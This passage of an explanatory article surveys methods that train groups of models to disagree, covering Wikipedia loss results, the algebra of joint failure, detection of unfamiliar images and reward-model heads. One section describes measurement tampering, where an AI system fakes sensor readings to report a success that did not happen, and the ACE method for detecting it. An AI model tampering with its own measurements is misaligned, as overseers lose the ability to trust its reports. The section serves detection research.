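| How the models were made different | Loss on Wikipedia (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| New seeds only | 7.68 |
| Penalty for similar internal representations, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for different predictions, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
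| More weight on words that an earlier model got wrong | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on words that an earlier model was unsure about | 7.65 |

Repeated runs typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03, so Yunis found no significant improvement. Weighting some models more heavily than others didn't help either. New seeds were useful on their own, since groups of small models predicted Wikipedia text better than one larger model.

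Yunis attributes the internal penalty's failure to the difficulty of the task. An image classifier has spare capacity once it has learned its classes, but a language model needs most of its capacity to predict text. The language models' internal representations came to look different, but the corrections that training would make to them stayed much the same, which suggests that the models' behaviour had hardly changed.

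Another drawback of rewarding different predictions, also seen in image classifiers, is that it rewards models for moving away from right answers. Yunis thinks progress depends on finding parts of the data that lead to a different solution. DivDis and D-BAT have something like this in their second, unlabelled dataset. Yunis applied penalties and rewards to the training text itself, so the results don't show whether a well-chosen unlabelled set would help language models.

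### From disagreement to joint failure

Call an input *ambiguous* if solutions that fit the training labels can give it different answers. On the ambiguous inputs, let the error rates of models A and B be eA and eB, let d be the share on which they disagree, and let J be the share on which both are wrong. With only two possible labels, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. Adding the error rates counts each of those inputs once and each joint failure twice:

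eA + eB = d + 2J,

and therefore

J = (eA + eB − d) / 2.

More disagreement reduces joint failures only if the error rates don't rise by as much:

| A is wrong | B is wrong | They disagree | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

From the second row to the third, disagreement rises by 20 percentage points but joint failure stays the same, because all the extra disagreement comes from new mistakes by B.

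The bottom row shows D-BAT's ideal. The two models never fail together, so their covariance is −eA × eB, the lowest possible for those error rates. Under Littlewood and Miller's model, this would be a perfect pair. But J = 0 and d = 1 also mean that eA + eB = 1, so any reduction in one model's error rate raises the other's by the same amount.

An equal vote between these two models is always tied. Adding a third model would break every tie, so the group would be exactly as accurate as the third model. Averaging the two models' probabilities favours whichever model is more confident, which may not be the correct one. Picking one of the two at random gives an average error rate of 50% on these inputs, even if one of them is perfect.

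A 1-out-of-2 system avoids the tie by treating one answer as safe. If two protection channels disagree about every ambiguous event and either can shut down the reactor, they will catch every dangerous ambiguous event but also shut down the reactor for every harmless one. A single channel that always shut down on ambiguous events would do the same.

Disagreement training can therefore help by identifying ambiguous inputs for a person or another system to deal with, or by supplying a better model for someone to choose.

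### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Sending every ambiguous input to a person takes the same number of checks however often the first model was right. If 50 inputs in 1,000 are ambiguous, the 50 checks prevent 30 mistakes if the first model would have got 30 of those inputs wrong, and none if it would have got them all right.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* reports how well heads trained to disagree about blurred images can flag unfamiliar satellite and aerial images. The researchers attached five small heads to a network they had already trained and then kept fixed. Such heads tend to make nearly the same predictions when trained in the ordinary way.

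They chose blurring after testing several ways of altering images on five separately trained networks. Rotating an image or cutting out part of it left the networks fairly confident, while a strong blur made them much less certain and increased their disagreement roughly twelvefold. A blurred image also keeps its broad layout, unlike an image covered in random noise.

The next table shows how many unfamiliar images each system accepted as familiar when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. Spikformer and ResNet19 are the two types of network, and UCM and AID are collections of aerial images that the networks had not seen:

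| | Five separate networks | Three networks, five ordinary heads each | Three networks, five disagreeing heads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer, UCM | 23.7% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| Spikformer, AID | 22.9% | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| ResNet19, UCM | 33.6% | 34.3% | 32.0% |
| ResNet19, AID | 31.8% | 31.9% | 31.1% |

Disagreement training helped Spikformer much more than ResNet19. It hardly affected accuracy on familiar images. The three networks with their heads needed about 38% less storage than five separate networks.

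These figures come from flagging images by the confidence of the averaged prediction. When images were flagged by the amount of disagreement instead, the Spikformer system with disagreeing heads accepted 25.8% of the unfamiliar UCM images, up from 14.8%. On unfamiliar images whose categories overlapped with the training ones, flagging by disagreement worked slightly better with five separate Spikformers and clearly better with five separate ResNet19s. Blurring seems to be a useful stand-in for some unfamiliar images but not all.

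Disagreement can also come from a single training run. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compares the predictions of versions saved during training with those of the final model. The system declines to answer if the predictions for an input kept changing, especially at stages when a change is a strong sign of error.

### Choosing a model with outside information

Choosing between the models requires information from outside the training labels, but very little is needed if the models always disagree on ambiguous inputs. Suppose one is wrong on 10% of these inputs and the other on 90%. A correct label for one of them, chosen at random, identifies the better model 90% of the time, and a majority of three such labels does so 97% of the time.

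Knowing how the problem works can replace labels altogether. Daniels and colleagues tested this on *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system interferes with the sensors meant to show whether its actions had a good outcome. In the trusted training examples, the sensors report a good outcome exactly when the outcome is good, so a model could learn to predict either the outcome or the sensor report. In the untrusted examples, the system may have faked the sensor readings.

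The system never tampers when the outcome is good, so if the two heads disagree, the sensors are reporting a success that didn't happen, and the head that outputs "no" is right. Daniels and colleagues used this in ACE by training the heads to disagree only in that direction. ACE ranked real successes above fake ones almost as well as the best existing method on one dataset, and came second to it on another. On both datasets, DivDis did worse than ACE but better than the simpler methods.

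The best existing method looks for traces of tampering in the separate sensor readings, whereas ACE used only whether all the sensors reported success. ACE might therefore still work against a system that leaves no such traces. The language models in this test had at most about a billion parameters, so the result is only an early sign that the approach could work on current models.

A similar need for outside information arises with *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Ordinary training already produces some variety among reward models. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward heads trained on the same data, on top of one unchanged language model, gave substantially different scores to the same answers.

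*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of variety to adapt a reward model to a particular user. The method, HyRe, trains up to 100 heads without rewarding disagreement, and adds a different fixed random function to each head's output so that the heads continue to differ. The user then labels a few comparisons between answers, and each head gets a weight proportional to exp(−number of mistakes). After five comparisons, a head with no mistakes has about 20 times the weight of a head with three.

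They tested HyRe on whether a reward model picks the more helpful or the more harmless of two answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original single model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Equal average of the heads | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Heads weighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Heads weighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Model retrained on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
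| Model retrained on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Averaging the heads equally did worse than the original model on both tests, because the heads had learned different preferences. Weighting them for harmlessness raised accuracy by almost seven points over the equal average, but retraining the model raised it far more. Lee, Williams and colleagues point out that new weights can't produce a preference that the heads don't cover. Rewarding disagreement during training might widen the range of preferences the heads cover, but they didn't test this.

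More data doesn't always provide the missing information. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied training data from several sources, such as different hospitals. If the spurious feature behaves the same way at every source, it can be impossible to identify the right feature even with unlimited data. If its behavior varies, a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones. In one of their models, halving the variation between sources quadruples the number of examples needed. They also show that, assuming a certain search problem is hard, the data can contain enough information to identify the right feature even though no practical algorithm can find it.

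### More than two possible answers

With more than two labels, two models can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a horse on sand. One model answers "camel" because of the sand, and the other answers "cow" because of the animal's shape. If two models disagree on every ambiguous input, at least one of them is always wrong, so

eA + eB − J = 1, or J = eA + eB − 1.

If one model is wrong on 70% of inputs and the other is wrong on 60% of the same inputs, both are wrong on at least 30%. Two models that always disagree are guaranteed never to fail together only if there are just two labels, since one of them must then be right. With more labels, both can be wrong in different ways. Their disagreement still shows that an input needs attention, but choosing one of the two answers may not help.

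Sometimes, however, combining two wrong models gives a right answer. Suppose their probabilities for the horse are:

| | Horse | Camel | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of several models can favour the right answer even when each model gives its highest probability to a wrong one. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* describes many such cases with WiSE-FT, a method that combines two models. It explains that when the models use many different spurious features, each feature has less influence on the combined answer. Averaging can therefore help when there are many labels, even if no single model has found the right feature, provided that the models make different mistakes and still give the right answer a fairly high probability.

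### Flaws in the shared labels

Disagreement training requires every model to fit the same labelled examples, so every model learns any consistent mistake in them. Suppose whoever labelled the training photographs called every calf a camel. DivDis and D-BAT would both penalise a model for labelling those calves differently, so a calf in a new photograph would have a difficulty close to 1. The models would agree that it was a camel, and comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake. A faulty requirement has the same effect on programs that several teams write from it.

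The labels used to choose between models can have the same flaw. If the people who mislabelled the calves also label the extra photographs, they may pick the model that best reproduces their mistake. Detecting the mistake requires labels from someone who doesn't share it, or other evidence about what the animals are.

Labels can also hide disagreement between the people who supplied them. Developers often train reward models on labels that each combine several people's choices between two answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when people had disagreed as when they had mostly agreed, even when the training data included every person's choice. Several models trained on the combined labels could each learn to favor one answer strongly on questions that divided people.

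*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead fits a group of reward models to the share of people who preferred each answer. If three-quarters of people prefer the first of two answers, six models out of eight should prefer it too. A single model that perfectly predicted the majority's choice would still represent that choice as unanimous. In tests, groups of eight matched the actual shares better than such a model would, and their members had learned distinct preferences. This method preserves differences of opinion that a combined label would erase, but a mistake made by everyone who supplied the labels would also appear in the shares.
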